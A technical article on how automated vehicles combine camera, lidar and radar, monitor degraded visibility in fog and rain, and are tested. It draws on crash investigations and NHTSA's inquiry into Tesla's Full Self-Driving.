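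Weather can make false alarms coincide too. If all of these errors happen in heavy rain, which makes up 1% of driving, each sensor's error rate is a hundred times higher then. The two sensors would agree on a false obstacle about once every 2.8 hours, averaged over all driving. Requiring agreement therefore protects against false alarms less than it seems to, and it makes the system miss more pedestrians in fog than in clear weather.

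#### Weighing a sensor that detects nothing

A better rule weighs a missing detection by how often the sensor misses objects in the current conditions. In clear air, the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, so if it detects nobody, the odds that someone is there fall about a thousandfold. In fog, it misses half of all pedestrians, so detecting nobody should only halve the odds.

Suppose the odds of a pedestrian at a given spot are 1 to 1,000 before any sensor reading. With the radar's figures above, a radar detection raises them to about even. If the camera then detects nobody and the software gives this result its clear-air weight, the odds fall back to about 1 to 1,000 and the vehicle drives on. With the correct weight for fog, the odds fall only to 1 in favor and 2 against, a one-in-three chance that someone is there, which is ample reason to slow down. The fusion stage can apply the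 right weight only if it has information that the camera is in fog.

### What the sensors received and what the system did

Crash investigations can sometimes show whether a sensor failed to detect something or the fusion stage failed to use the detection. None of the three cases below involved fog, rain or snow, so they are evidence about fusion and decision rules, not about weather.

#### Williston, 2016

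On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove at 74 mph (119 km/h) under a lorry trailer crossing the road near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. It was a clear afternoon, and the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of the agency's defect investigation. In seven seconds the car covered about 230 metres, roughly twice its stopping distance.

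The Tesla's automatic braking required the camera and the radar to agree, and according to NHTSA neither was likely to recognise this target. The camera's software classified vehicles by comparing them with a large set of rear-view vehicle images, and the side of a trailer did not count as a valid target. The radar software looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the lorry was crossing its path.

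The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no indication in the car's data that the system identified the lorry, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object (*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017). The images recovered from the car did not cover the crash, so the camera's exact view is unknown.

If neither sensor's software recognised the trailer, dropping the rule that both sensors had to agree would not have helped. The camera and radar shared a blind spot because their designers had built both to prevent rear-end collisions. None of the dozen carmakers NHTSA asked had designed its automatic braking for crossing traffic at the time, and the agency found no defect. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, to which Autopilot's design contributed.

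#### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the vehicle's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and its lidar detected her soon afterwards. The vehicle was travelling at about 70 km/h, so it was roughly 110 metres away when the radar detected her, and it needed about 41 metres to stop.

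The shared software wasted this time because it kept changing how it classified Herzberg. It labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, since it made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept treating a person who was steadily crossing the road as an object that had just appeared, and often as a stationary one.

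About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software predicted a likely collision. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and this used up nearly all the remaining time. The safety operator was looking at a phone, which the NTSB considered the probable cause of the crash. More sensors would have made little difference, because the tracker would have discarded the history of their detections too. Darkness doesn't explain the failure either, since the radar and lidar had both detected the pedestrian.

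#### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving assistant, hit stationary cars on motorways at night, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the cars braked in either crash.

Each Ford had a forward camera and a radar. Its collision warning could respond to a moving object using radar alone, but automatic braking needed high confidence from the two sensors combined. Cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h), even if the sensors had detected them. The two cars were traveling at 74.7 and 72.4 mph, so cruise control would not have braked even for a perfect detection. That left automatic braking as the only automatic protection.

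Ford told the NTSB that it chose the speed limit because the sensors could mistake signs or bridges for stationary cars, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. The physics of radar makes such mistakes plausible. At 120 km/h, a car needs about 109 metres to stop. At that distance, the 10-centimetre radar antenna from the earlier calculation cannot separate objects less than about 4 metres apart sideways, which is more than a lane's width. The Doppler shift cannot distinguish a stationary car from a bridge either, because both approach at the same speed.

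In San Antonio, the weather was clear and the road was dry and lit by street lamps. Automatic braking was on, but the car never triggered it. The module that should have saved each sensor's detections and confidence recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. Investigators know that the combined system did not respond to the stationary car, but not whether the camera, the radar or both detected it. In Philadelphia, the system also failed to brake, although the forward camera was working and saved an image every second up to the impact.

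The NTSB concluded that the combination of a stationary car, motorway speed and night-time was probably beyond the system's capabilities, but it did not single out darkness. Both drivers were distracted, and the one in Philadelphia was also impaired and driving 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Vehicles should store what each channel detected before fusion, along with the final decision, in a form that survives a crash. That record was missing here, and without it nobody can tell which of them failed.

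### One fused channel or two separate ones

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* recommends replacing a fused network with separate networks and combining their results afterwards if the fused network does worse with one sensor missing than a network built for the remaining sensor. Ge and colleagues also trained single-sensor versions of MetaBEV, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches.

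| Data available | One network trained for all cases | Separate network for that sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 39.0% | 49.4% |
| Lidar only | 63.6% | 64.2% |
| Camera and lidar | 68.0% | Not applicable |

The fused network scores about four points higher than the lidar network when both sensors work, but about ten points lower than a dedicated camera network when the lidar fails. A safety engineer might well give up that gain to avoid the larger loss, but a vehicle doesn't have to choose, since it can run a fused network for everyday accuracy and a simpler, separate channel to check it.

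Separate channels have drawbacks too. Engineers usually cannot train the networks together with the program that combines their results, so they lose some accuracy. They also have more software to maintain, and the vehicle needs enough computing power to run several networks at once.

How the sensors are grouped matters as much as the number of channels. If the radar and lidar channel in Weast's proposal is a fused network that has learned to depend on lidar, thick fog can disable both that channel and the camera channel, even while the radar still receives a clear echo from a pedestrian. Keeping the radar's detections separate until the final decision avoids this but causes more false alarms.

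#### The arbiter

A vehicle has only one set of brakes and one steering system, so a component called the arbiter must choose between two channels when they disagree. Even separate channels share the arbiter, and they usually also share the clock and calibration that let it compare their results.

With the miss rates in the worked example, the radar detects an object that the camera misses for only about one object in 1,000 in clear air, but for 49.4% of objects in fog. If the arbiter wrongly dismisses a tenth of these radar-only detections, it adds about one missed object in 10,000 in clear air, but raises the share of missed objects from 0.6% to 5.5% in fog. Millions of kilometres in good weather could therefore leave the arbiter's most important decisions almost untested.

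Unlike a fusion network, an arbiter can be simple enough for engineers to write down its rules and check each one. It can also match the vehicle's response to the strength of the evidence. If one channel detects a pedestrian and the other doesn't, the vehicle can slow from 50 to 30 km/h, which shortens its stopping distance from 23 metres to 10. The arbiter can reserve emergency braking for when the evidence is stronger or the pedestrian is closer. A false alarm then delays the vehicle by a few seconds rather than risking a rear-end collision.

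Uber's test vehicle, a Volvo, had the hardware for an independent second channel. It came from the factory with its own automatic braking, but Uber disabled this whenever Uber's software was driving.

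## Detecting lost visibility and responding in time

A degradation monitor is software that estimates, during operation, whether a sensor or a network is still reliable. A fusion stage needs this information because it can discount a camera that detects nobody in fog only if it has some sign of the fog. The monitor has to be quick, because a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second. It also has to be right most of the time, or drivers will ignore it.

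### What a monitor can measure

Fog softens edges, so the simplest monitors measure how sharp an image is. They compare the brightness of each pixel, *I*₀, with that of its four neighbours:

*L* = 4*I*₀ − (*I*₁ + *I*₂ + *I*₃ + *I*₄)

*L* is close to zero in a smooth area and far from zero at an edge. If it is close to zero almost everywhere, the image is probably foggy, blurred or very dark. A monitor can also track average brightness and contrast. Engineers often measure contrast as the standard deviation of the pixels' brightness.

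A monitor that relies on only one of these numbers can misjudge visibility. In their test hall in Ingolstadt, Sezgin and colleagues measured the highest contrast in the daytime fog images, because the fog spread the pixels over a wider range of brightness than dry air did. A monitor that treated low contrast as a sign of fog would have rated those images the clearest.

A camera can also estimate the visibility itself from objects that ought to look alike. By Koschmieder's law, the difference in brightness between white paint and asphalt shrinks exponentially with distance. Suppose that it is 30 levels for a lane marking 20 metres away and 11 levels for one 40 metres away. Then

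*α* = ln(30/11)/(40 − 20) ≈ 0.05 per metre

and the visibility, 3/*α*, is about 60 metres. This needs daylight and visible paint, so it fails at night and on snow.

The road surface is a convenient reference for lidar because it is always there. In the Ingolstadt tests, the number of ground points fell from 14,000 to 2,000 although the road was still present, so the lidar must have lost range. This check resembles the one on the Airbus A330 that compared the measured airspeed with how fast an airliner can slow down, and it works even if every other sensor is failing too. However, it cannot easily distinguish fog from a wet road, which also returns fewer points.

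Blocked-lens detectors look for parts of the image that stay still while the car moves, such as a patch of mud against the changing texture of the road. The method doesn't work in a parked car, and it works poorly on an even film because the film has no edges to detect. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that condensation can form between the lens and the outer cover of Tesla's cameras and that the software sometimes fails to detect it, but the article offers no test data for the claim.

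Another approach is to run several networks on the same image and measure how much their outputs differ. If one network gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9 and another gives 0.2, the difference is a reason to slow the vehicle down. But if fog hides the pedestrian from all the networks, they all report an empty road and the measured uncertainty is zero. Comparing sensors has the same weakness, because fog can hide the pedestrian from both a camera and a lidar, and only a radar would then give a different result.

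Weather stations, forecasts and reports from other vehicles are a valuable cross-check because they do not depend on the car's own sensors. But a station ten kilometres away may be in sunshine while the car enters a fog bank, and weather services cannot report mud on the car's sensors.

### A monitor built from rain and fog tests

Sezgin and colleagues used statistics like these to build an early monitor for camera, lidar and radar. They chose fuzzy logic over a neural network because engineers need to be able to inspect methods used for vehicle safety. An ordinary rule has a fixed limit, such as "the image is blurred if its sharpness is below 20". A fuzzy rule can treat an image as 70% blurred and combine such degrees, as in "if the image is fairly blurred and very bright, the camera's performance is poor". Each rule set takes two inputs, and a tree of these sets produces a rating of good,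 moderate or poor. A genetic algorithm built and tuned the trees by repeatedly varying the rules and keeping the versions that worked best.

The tuning needed a correct rating for every frame. Sezgin and colleagues derived these ratings from the number of radar points on the white test car, the spread of the lidar points on it, and its score and bounding box from a camera detector. Lidar and radar performance depends on distance, so each of these two sensors has a separate tree for every two metres of distance.

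In fog, the monitor rated the lidar good at close range and worse further out, which helps the software that plans the vehicle's speed. For radar, it also marked the distances and speeds at which rain was producing false detections, so that software further along the pipeline could discount detections there and keep the rest.

The camera ratings are less reassuring, because the monitor rated one daytime fog image good and one night-time fog image moderate when visibility in the hall was only about 8 metres. The detector had found the car in both images, so the ratings followed from how the monitor was tuned. They show that a detector can find a nearby white car, but not the distance at which it would stop detecting a pedestrian. Sezgin and colleagues published examples of the monitor's output but no rates of missed degradation or false alarms.

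### Newer methods and their error rates

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a small network to warn of trouble before a detector fails. From a single image, it estimates the severity *s*, from 0 to 1, of twelve kinds of degradation, including fog, glare and a blocked lens. It then combines them into a health index:

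*H* = (1 − *s*₁)^*k*₁ × (1 − *s*₂)^*k*₂ × … × (1 − *s*₁₂)^*k*₁₂

The exponent *k* is larger for more dangerous problems, at 1.30 for fog, 1.65 for glare and 1.84 for a blocked lens. Aher treats an index of at least 0.9 as healthy, one below 0.6 as critical, and anything in between as degraded. Fog of severity 0.3 gives an index of 0.63 (degraded), while a blockage of the same severity gives 0.52 (critical). One serious problem can pull the whole index down because the terms are multiplied, whereas an average over twelve numbers would hide it.

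Aher trained the network on ordinary driving images with artificial degradation, because real recordings rarely come with a measured severity. The index was off by an average of 0.064. With the alarm set at 0.8, it went off an average of 0.47 severity units before the YOLOv8 detector failed, across the seven kinds of degradation that caused failure.

The warning time from a lead of 0.47 severity units depends on how quickly the fog thickens. If severity rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 200 metres of road, the lead is 94 metres, or 3.4 seconds at 100 km/h. If it rises over 20 metres, as at the edge of a dense bank, the lead is a third of a second. The lead is also partly due to a sensitive alarm. Fog alone takes the index below 0.8 at a severity of only about 0.16, so a vehicle that slowed down at every alarm would often slow down while its detector was still working.

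Taylor and colleagues left the detector unchanged and adjusted its score threshold to the weather. On real photographs, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all weather, above the 20% target. Using a separate threshold for each kind of weather kept misses at about 19% in all of them, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A vehicle must identify the weather to use these thresholds, and the camera-only weather estimators they tried did not distinguish fog from other weather.

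They therefore proposed a rule that needs no weather label. It estimates the probability *p* that each detected box contains a real object. A designer chooses *λ*, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. Dropping the box then costs *λp* on average and keeping it costs 1 − *p*, so the software keeps it if

*p* ≥ 1/(1 + *λ*)

Setting *λ* to 9 keeps any box with at least a 10% chance of being real. This makes better use of weak detections, but it cannot recover a pedestrian for whom the detector produced no box because, as Taylor and colleagues write, "a miss leaves no trace at run time".

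### When the monitor shares the camera

A monitor that uses the same camera as the detector is still useful. Fog that hides a pedestrian also leaves clear signs of itself in the image, and the monitor only has to detect those signs. Monitoring is harder when an image with lost visibility looks like a normal one. A smooth grey area may be fog, an overcast sky or the side of a lorry. Beyond the headlamps, an unlit road looks black whether it is empty or has someone in dark clothes standing on it. A frozen camera can deliver a sharp, well-exposed picture of the road as it was a minute ago.

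If the monitor and detector were also trained on similar images, weather missing from those images can cause both to fail. The effect of this overlap can be calculated as it was for two cameras. In that example, both cameras missed the same 2,500 or so objects per million in fog. Suppose the vehicle stops driving whenever its monitor reports fog, and the monitor detects 95% of fog, measured by the number of objects the vehicle would meet in it. If the monitor's failures are independent of the cameras', about 125 joint misses per million remain, a twentyfold reduction. If the 5% of fog it misses is exactly the fog in which both cameras miss everything, 500 remain, a fivefold reduction.

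False alarms give designers a reason to delay warnings. If a monitor recognises 95% of foggy minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of clear ones, and fog makes up 1% of driving, then 10,000 minutes of driving would produce 95 correct warnings and 99 false ones, or about one false warning every 1.7 hours. Requiring two seconds of bad images before each warning removes many false warnings, but a car at 100 km/h travels another 56 metres in that time.

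### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

NHTSA is investigating whether a monitor of this kind failed in Tesla's cars. Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, relies on cameras alone to steer, accelerate and brake while a driver supervises. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise a poor view and warn the driver.

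NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four reports of Teslas crashing in sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions while FSD was engaged. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, and the suspected problem was that the system's controls did not react appropriately to reduced visibility.

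On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It now counted nine crashes, which had killed one person and injured another, and it planned to examine six more incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a narrower suspected problem than before, a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver, so the case now concerns the monitor itself.

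In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If that account is right, vehicle detection and its monitor failed in the same conditions, leaving only the driver to prevent a crash.

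NHTSA has made no final finding, and its letters use the term "alleged defect". It also cannot calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes without knowing how far the cars drove on FSD in poor visibility. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not by weather. There may have been more than nine such crashes, since Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

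#### The update and the photon-counting claim

The fatal crash took place on 28 November 2023, and Tesla submitted the required report on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. Even in those three, an earlier alert might only have reduced the speed of impact rather than prevented the crash. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

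Tesla's other answer is to process camera images differently. In April 2025, an analyst asked Elon Musk about glare, fog and dust, according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Musk said that glare does not blind the cameras because Tesla uses a "direct photon count", which bypasses the processor that normally turns sensor readings into a viewable picture. He said this method lets the cars drive "pretty much straight at the sun" and see in fog as well as people do, or slightly better.

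An image processor usually compresses the sensor's readings into fewer brightness levels, which can erase faint differences. Bypassing it can preserve those differences, but it cannot restore a pixel that was already saturated or remove sunlight that scattered inside the windscreen before reaching the sensor.

The gain in fog is probably small, because finer brightness levels do not remove noise, which would still hide the earlier example's dark coat in any single pixel. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results, the hardware and software versions that use the method, and an assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash.

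#### "Radar Saves Us"

The questions about photon counting come from NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 24-point letter dated 2 July 2026. The fourth point concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had handed over earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency requested the related emails, meeting notes, test records and technical reports.

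The contents of Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the document's title, and it bears on the wider dispute over camera-only driving. If it is correct, the most important questions for the defect case are when Tesla reached that conclusion and whether it applied to conditions like those in the nine crashes.

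Tesla's answers to other questions in the letter would provide information that outside researchers cannot get. NHTSA asks for the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of Tesla's monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for the greatest distance at which the cars detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Frequent false alarms would be one understandable reason, but the change also makes the alert easier to miss.

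#### Tesla's answers and the current status

Most of Tesla's answers to NHTSA are not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response confidential permanently, arguing that competitors would gain from them. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. Tesla made similar requests in December 2025 for data on 22 reported incidents and in March 2026 for data on eight.

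The July letter set a deadline of 12 August 2026. A week before that deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 points, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. As of early December, there appears to be no public version of the answers, no recall and no decision to close the case. Just Auto reports that NHTSA has to carry out an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall. According to Electrek, such analyses typically take up to 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.

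### How much time a warning has to leave

A vehicle can stop for an obstacle only if it detects the obstacle from further away than its stopping distance. At a speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a deceleration *a*, that distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 100 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 42 metres before the brakes act and 64 metres while they do, or 106 metres in all. If it detects a stopped lorry only 60 metres ahead, it hits the lorry at about 85 km/h. Solving the equation for speed gives the fastest that a vehicle can safely go:

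*v* = *a*(√(*t*² + 2*d*/*a*) − *t*)

At a detection distance of 60 metres, this is just under 70 km/h. The table also includes slippery roads, which often come with poor visibility, and keeps the reaction time at 1.5 seconds.

| Detection distance | Dry road, 6 m/s² | Wet road, 4 m/s² | Packed snow, 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 43 km/h | 38 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 60 m | 69 km/h | 60 km/h | 46 km/h |
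| 100 m | 96 km/h | 82 km/h | 62 km/h |

The distance in the table is how far away the obstacle is when the vehicle detects it, which can be much shorter than the visibility in a weather report. The lidar from the earlier calculation has a range of 120 metres in clear air, but in fog with a reported visibility of 60 metres it detects a pedestrian at about 29 metres. A vehicle that depended on this lidar would have to keep to about 42 km/h in that fog.

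The calculation also assumes that the vehicle has already slowed down when the obstacle comes into range. Suppose it enters a fog bank at 100 km/h, its monitor takes two seconds to confirm the fog, and it then slows to 70 km/h at a gentle 2 metres per second squared. It covers about 56 metres before it starts to slow and another 98 metres while slowing, so it drives too fast for its detection range for more than 150 metres. Harder braking shortens this distance but surprises the driver behind. A warning from a car that has just crossed the same fog bank would let the vehicle slow down before entering it, which is the best argument for sharing weather data across a fleet.

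In its letter, NHTSA divides the delay in much the same way. It requests the time from when the obscurity first comes into view to when the system detects it, from detection to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, and from the alert to the disengagement. A single "detection time" would not show which step used up the available time.

### Slowing, handing over, stopping or suspending service

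**Slowing down** is usually the best first response. It immediately shortens the stopping distance, does little harm if the alarm was false, and leaves time to confirm the problem. However, the vehicle needs an estimate of how far it can still detect objects, and a rating of "moderate" does not provide that distance. Driving very slowly on a motorway may also cause a rear-end collision.

A driver who has stopped paying attention needs longer than the 1.5 seconds in the calculation to take over. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake, a car at 100 km/h travels 139 metres before it begins to slow. Fog also limits what the driver can see, so the driver is a poor backup for a camera in fog, but a much better one when mud covers the lens and the windscreen is clean.

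The drivers in the nine Tesla crashes may not have realised that FSD had reached its limits or that they were responsible for intervening, according to NHTSA. The agency has also asked Tesla about 15 public statements that might have shaped drivers' expectations, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Tesla with a concern about a feature that would recommend FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy, the drivers least able to take over when the cameras lose their view.

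A driverless vehicle that can no longer detect what is ahead has one main option left, which is to stop. Stopping is safe in a car park, but a vehicle stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle like the lorry in the earlier calculation, which a driver arriving at 100 km/h in the same fog would hit at 85 km/h. The vehicle therefore has to start looking for a safe place to stop while it can still detect one, so the alarm for stopping must go off well before the sensors reach their limit.

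**Suspending service** avoids all of these problems for vehicles that have not yet set out, but vehicles already on the road still need somewhere to go. The decision depends on forecasts, so a cautious operator will lose some working hours to fog that never comes.

### One weather event, a whole fleet

Driverless cars that run the same software in the same fog are likely to reach their limit at about the same time, so they can block more of the road than one person pulling over would. In April 2023, five Waymo cars stopped in dense fog on a residential street in San Francisco and blocked the morning traffic. On 25 December 2025, Waymo paused its service across the San Francisco Bay Area because of a flash-flood warning. Pausing was the safer response, but it removed every car at once. A city that relied on robotaxis would therefore lose them when conditions were worst for walking and cycling.

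Remote assistance, in which staff answer a vehicle's requests for guidance, can fail in the same way. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars requested confirmation before crossing junctions. Waymo conceded that its staff could not keep up with the requests. Cars waited in traffic lanes and junctions, and congestion grew. Tesla said its ride-hailing cars in the city, which had human drivers, completed all their rides that day.

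The cause was a power cut, but fog could produce the same queue. Suppose that 500 cars each need three minutes of help and 30 people are on duty. The staff would be idle most of the time if the requests arrived evenly over a day, but if they all arrived with the fog, the last car would wait about 50 minutes. An operator that sizes its remote staff from average demand makes the same mistake as an engineer who multiplies two cameras' average miss rates. The operator can reduce the peak by sending cars to parking places in stages as the fog approaches, and by letting each car pull over without asking for permission.

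## Testing the system and judging the safety argument

A manufacturer that relies on radar when fog impairs its cameras needs to test both sensors in the same fog at the same time. Most of the tests described so far score one sensor or one network, and separate scores cannot show how often both sensors miss the same pedestrian. The test results then go into a safety case, which the law firm Sidley describes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell.

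### A test procedure

#### 1. Choose conditions and severities

The choice of test conditions starts from the operational design domain. "Light fog" is too vague to test, so the team replaces it with a measurable limit, such as a visibility of at least 50 metres at the 5% threshold. The team defines rain by its rate measured at the vehicle, and glare by the sun's height and direction. It tests at each limit and slightly beyond it, because a vehicle will sometimes cross a limit before its monitor reacts.

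Molloy and McDermid look for conditions that the limits leave out by adapting HAZOP, a method that chemical engineers developed to analyse flow through pipes. Analysts work through a list of prompts, each naming a type of deviation, and ask how that deviation could arise. Simple prompts for a whole vehicle include omission (it fails to brake when it should) and commission (it brakes when it should not). For weather that affects the channels at once, the analyst applies each prompt to all of them together.

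Five conditions at three severities require 15 tests if each condition is tested alone, 90 tests for two conditions at once, and 1,024 to cover every possible combination. Fog with a low sun should be tested early. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that fog density and the sun's height affected object detection more than any other weather setting, and that perception was most sensitive when dense fog and a low sun occurred together. The paper treats a low sun as a source of dim light, so glare in fog needs a separate test.

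#### 2. Expose every channel to the same scene

Fog in a chamber drifts and thins within minutes. If the team tests the camera on Monday and the lidar on Tuesday, nobody can tell whether both sensors would have missed the same pedestrian. All four channels of the example vehicle therefore have to record the same dummy at the same moment, from their real positions on the car and with synchronised clocks. The team also needs an instrument that measures visibility along the line of sight, and a way to record the dummy's position that fog doesn't affect, such as surveyed marks on the floor.

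#### 3. Count joint misses

As before, a miss means a channel fails to detect the dummy in time for the vehicle to stop. The team records which channels missed in each encounter so it can count directly how often channels miss together.

#### 4. Test the complete vehicle

The vehicle then drives towards the dummy with its fusion stage, monitor, cleaning system and brakes all working. The team records when each channel detected the dummy, whether the fusion stage kept the detection, when the monitor raised an alarm, and the speed of any impact. The team also repeats some runs with an empty washer tank or a failed heater. In the tests that Grant describes, AAA aimed a water jet at the windscreens of finished cars and counted collisions. A collision shows that the car failed, but engineers need the record from each channel to find out why.

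### What each test method can show

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fog or rain chamber | Joint misses at a measured visibility, repeatedly | Long distances, natural drop sizes, days of dirt |
| Recorded dataset | Performance on real weather and traffic | How the vehicle would have responded; often the visibility |
| Synthetic corruption | Which networks are sensitive to which change | Miss rates on a real road |
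| Fault injection in simulation | Whether a sensor fault leads to a crash | How often the fault occurs, or whether the simulated weather is realistic |
| Road driving | Real combinations of weather, dirt and traffic | Rare conditions in useful numbers; objects that every channel missed |

Recorded datasets can hide joint misses. If people label the recordings from the camera images and lidar points, they cannot label a pedestrian who appears in neither. The joint miss is then not counted, so the sensors seem better than they are. A dataset for measuring joint misses needs a separate record of who was on the road, for example from satellite receivers carried by test pedestrians.

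Road logs have the same gap, but they do record late detections. A pedestrian whom every channel missed at 23 metres may appear in all of them at 12 metres, which would be too late for a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h to stop. Operators can collect these first-detection distances without waiting for a collision, although the method still leaves out anyone the vehicle never detected.

Fault injection can test failures that are too dangerous to try on a road. FADE used it on Baidu's Apollo. Its value depends on simulating the same weather for every sensor. A simulator that puts the camera in fog with a visibility of 50 metres but leaves the lidar in clear air will make the vehicle appear to have redundancy it doesn't have.

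Each test method has different gaps, so a convincing programme combines several. Zoox told Grant that it also simulates its whole driving system with degraded sensor data to see how this affects perception and safety. It sent test cars to Seattle, where the wetter climate helps it check the hardware that clears water and debris from the sensors.

### The 2026 fault taxonomy and toolkit

In November 2026, Possenti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano published a classification of sensor faults that covers cameras, lidar and radar. It groups faults by cause and comes with free software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded data.

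| Cause | Camera routines | Lidar routines | Radar routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, such as a cracked lens | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environment, such as rain or dirt | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration, such as a shifted mounting | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software inside the sensor, such as late frames | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Combinations, such as a cracked lens with condensation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 41 | 27 | 26 |

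Faults that vary in strength can be mild, moderate, severe or extreme. A tester can make a fault last for a chosen run of frames, and the software labels each altered frame with the fault, its severity and the affected part of the sensor. The toolkit is useful for testing degradation monitors because these labels show exactly when a fault began, so the tester can measure how long the monitor took to detect it.

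The published evidence for the toolkit consists of pictures made by altering one camera image, one lidar scan and one radar scan from Boreas, a dataset of drives in different seasons. For some lidar and radar faults, Possenti and colleagues chose the most visible result from 100 random patterns. They did not measure how the faults affect a detector, and they have not calibrated the four levels against real degraded sensors. They therefore advise users to treat results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures.

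The lidar fog routine shows why. It weakens each echo by the same exponential law as in the earlier fog calculation, then deletes every point beyond the visibility distance, as defined by the 2% threshold. At an extinction coefficient of 0.06 per metre, this leaves weakened points out to 65 metres, whereas the earlier estimate was that a lidar could detect a pedestrian only out to 26 metres. Possenti and colleagues state that the cut-off is a simple way to set severity and does not model detection range. A tester who overlooked this could conclude that the lidar was a good backup in fog.

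Simulating the same weather for several sensors also takes extra work. The toolkit handles the three sensors' data separately and adds at most one fault to each frame. To put the camera and lidar in the same fog, a tester has to write two matching plans, and nothing guarantees that "severe" means the same visibility in both.

#### The warning about redundancy

Possenti and colleagues warn that redundancy may not be enough when several sensors degrade together or when the data go wrong before fusion. Fusion software often assumes that the sensors degrade independently and that their measurements agree. A delay inside a sensor breaks the second assumption. The toolkit can delay camera frames by up to 0.8 seconds and radar frames by up to 2 seconds. At 50 km/h, the longest delays would make a stationary pedestrian ahead appear 11 metres too far away in the camera data and 28 metres too far away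 in the radar data. Giving less weight to poor images would not help, because the late frames are clear.

They consider it reasonable to assume independence for isolated environmental conditions, such as when the sun blinds a camera but the radar still measures distance. That is true of a camera and a radar, but too generous as a general rule, because fog alone weakens both cameras and lidar.

### How many encounters are enough

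Suppose that a vehicle meets *n* pedestrians in dense fog, and at least one channel detects each of them in time. If the true joint miss rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Showing a joint-miss rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 fog encounters without a joint miss. One joint miss raises the requirement to about 4,700 encounters, and two raise it to about 6,300.

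A vehicle must be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. In the worked example, all four channels miss the same object 0.9 times per thousand in fog, which just meets the target. A vehicle with that rate would get through 3,000 encounters without a joint miss only about 7% of the time. One with a rate of 0.1 per thousand would pass about 74% of the time.

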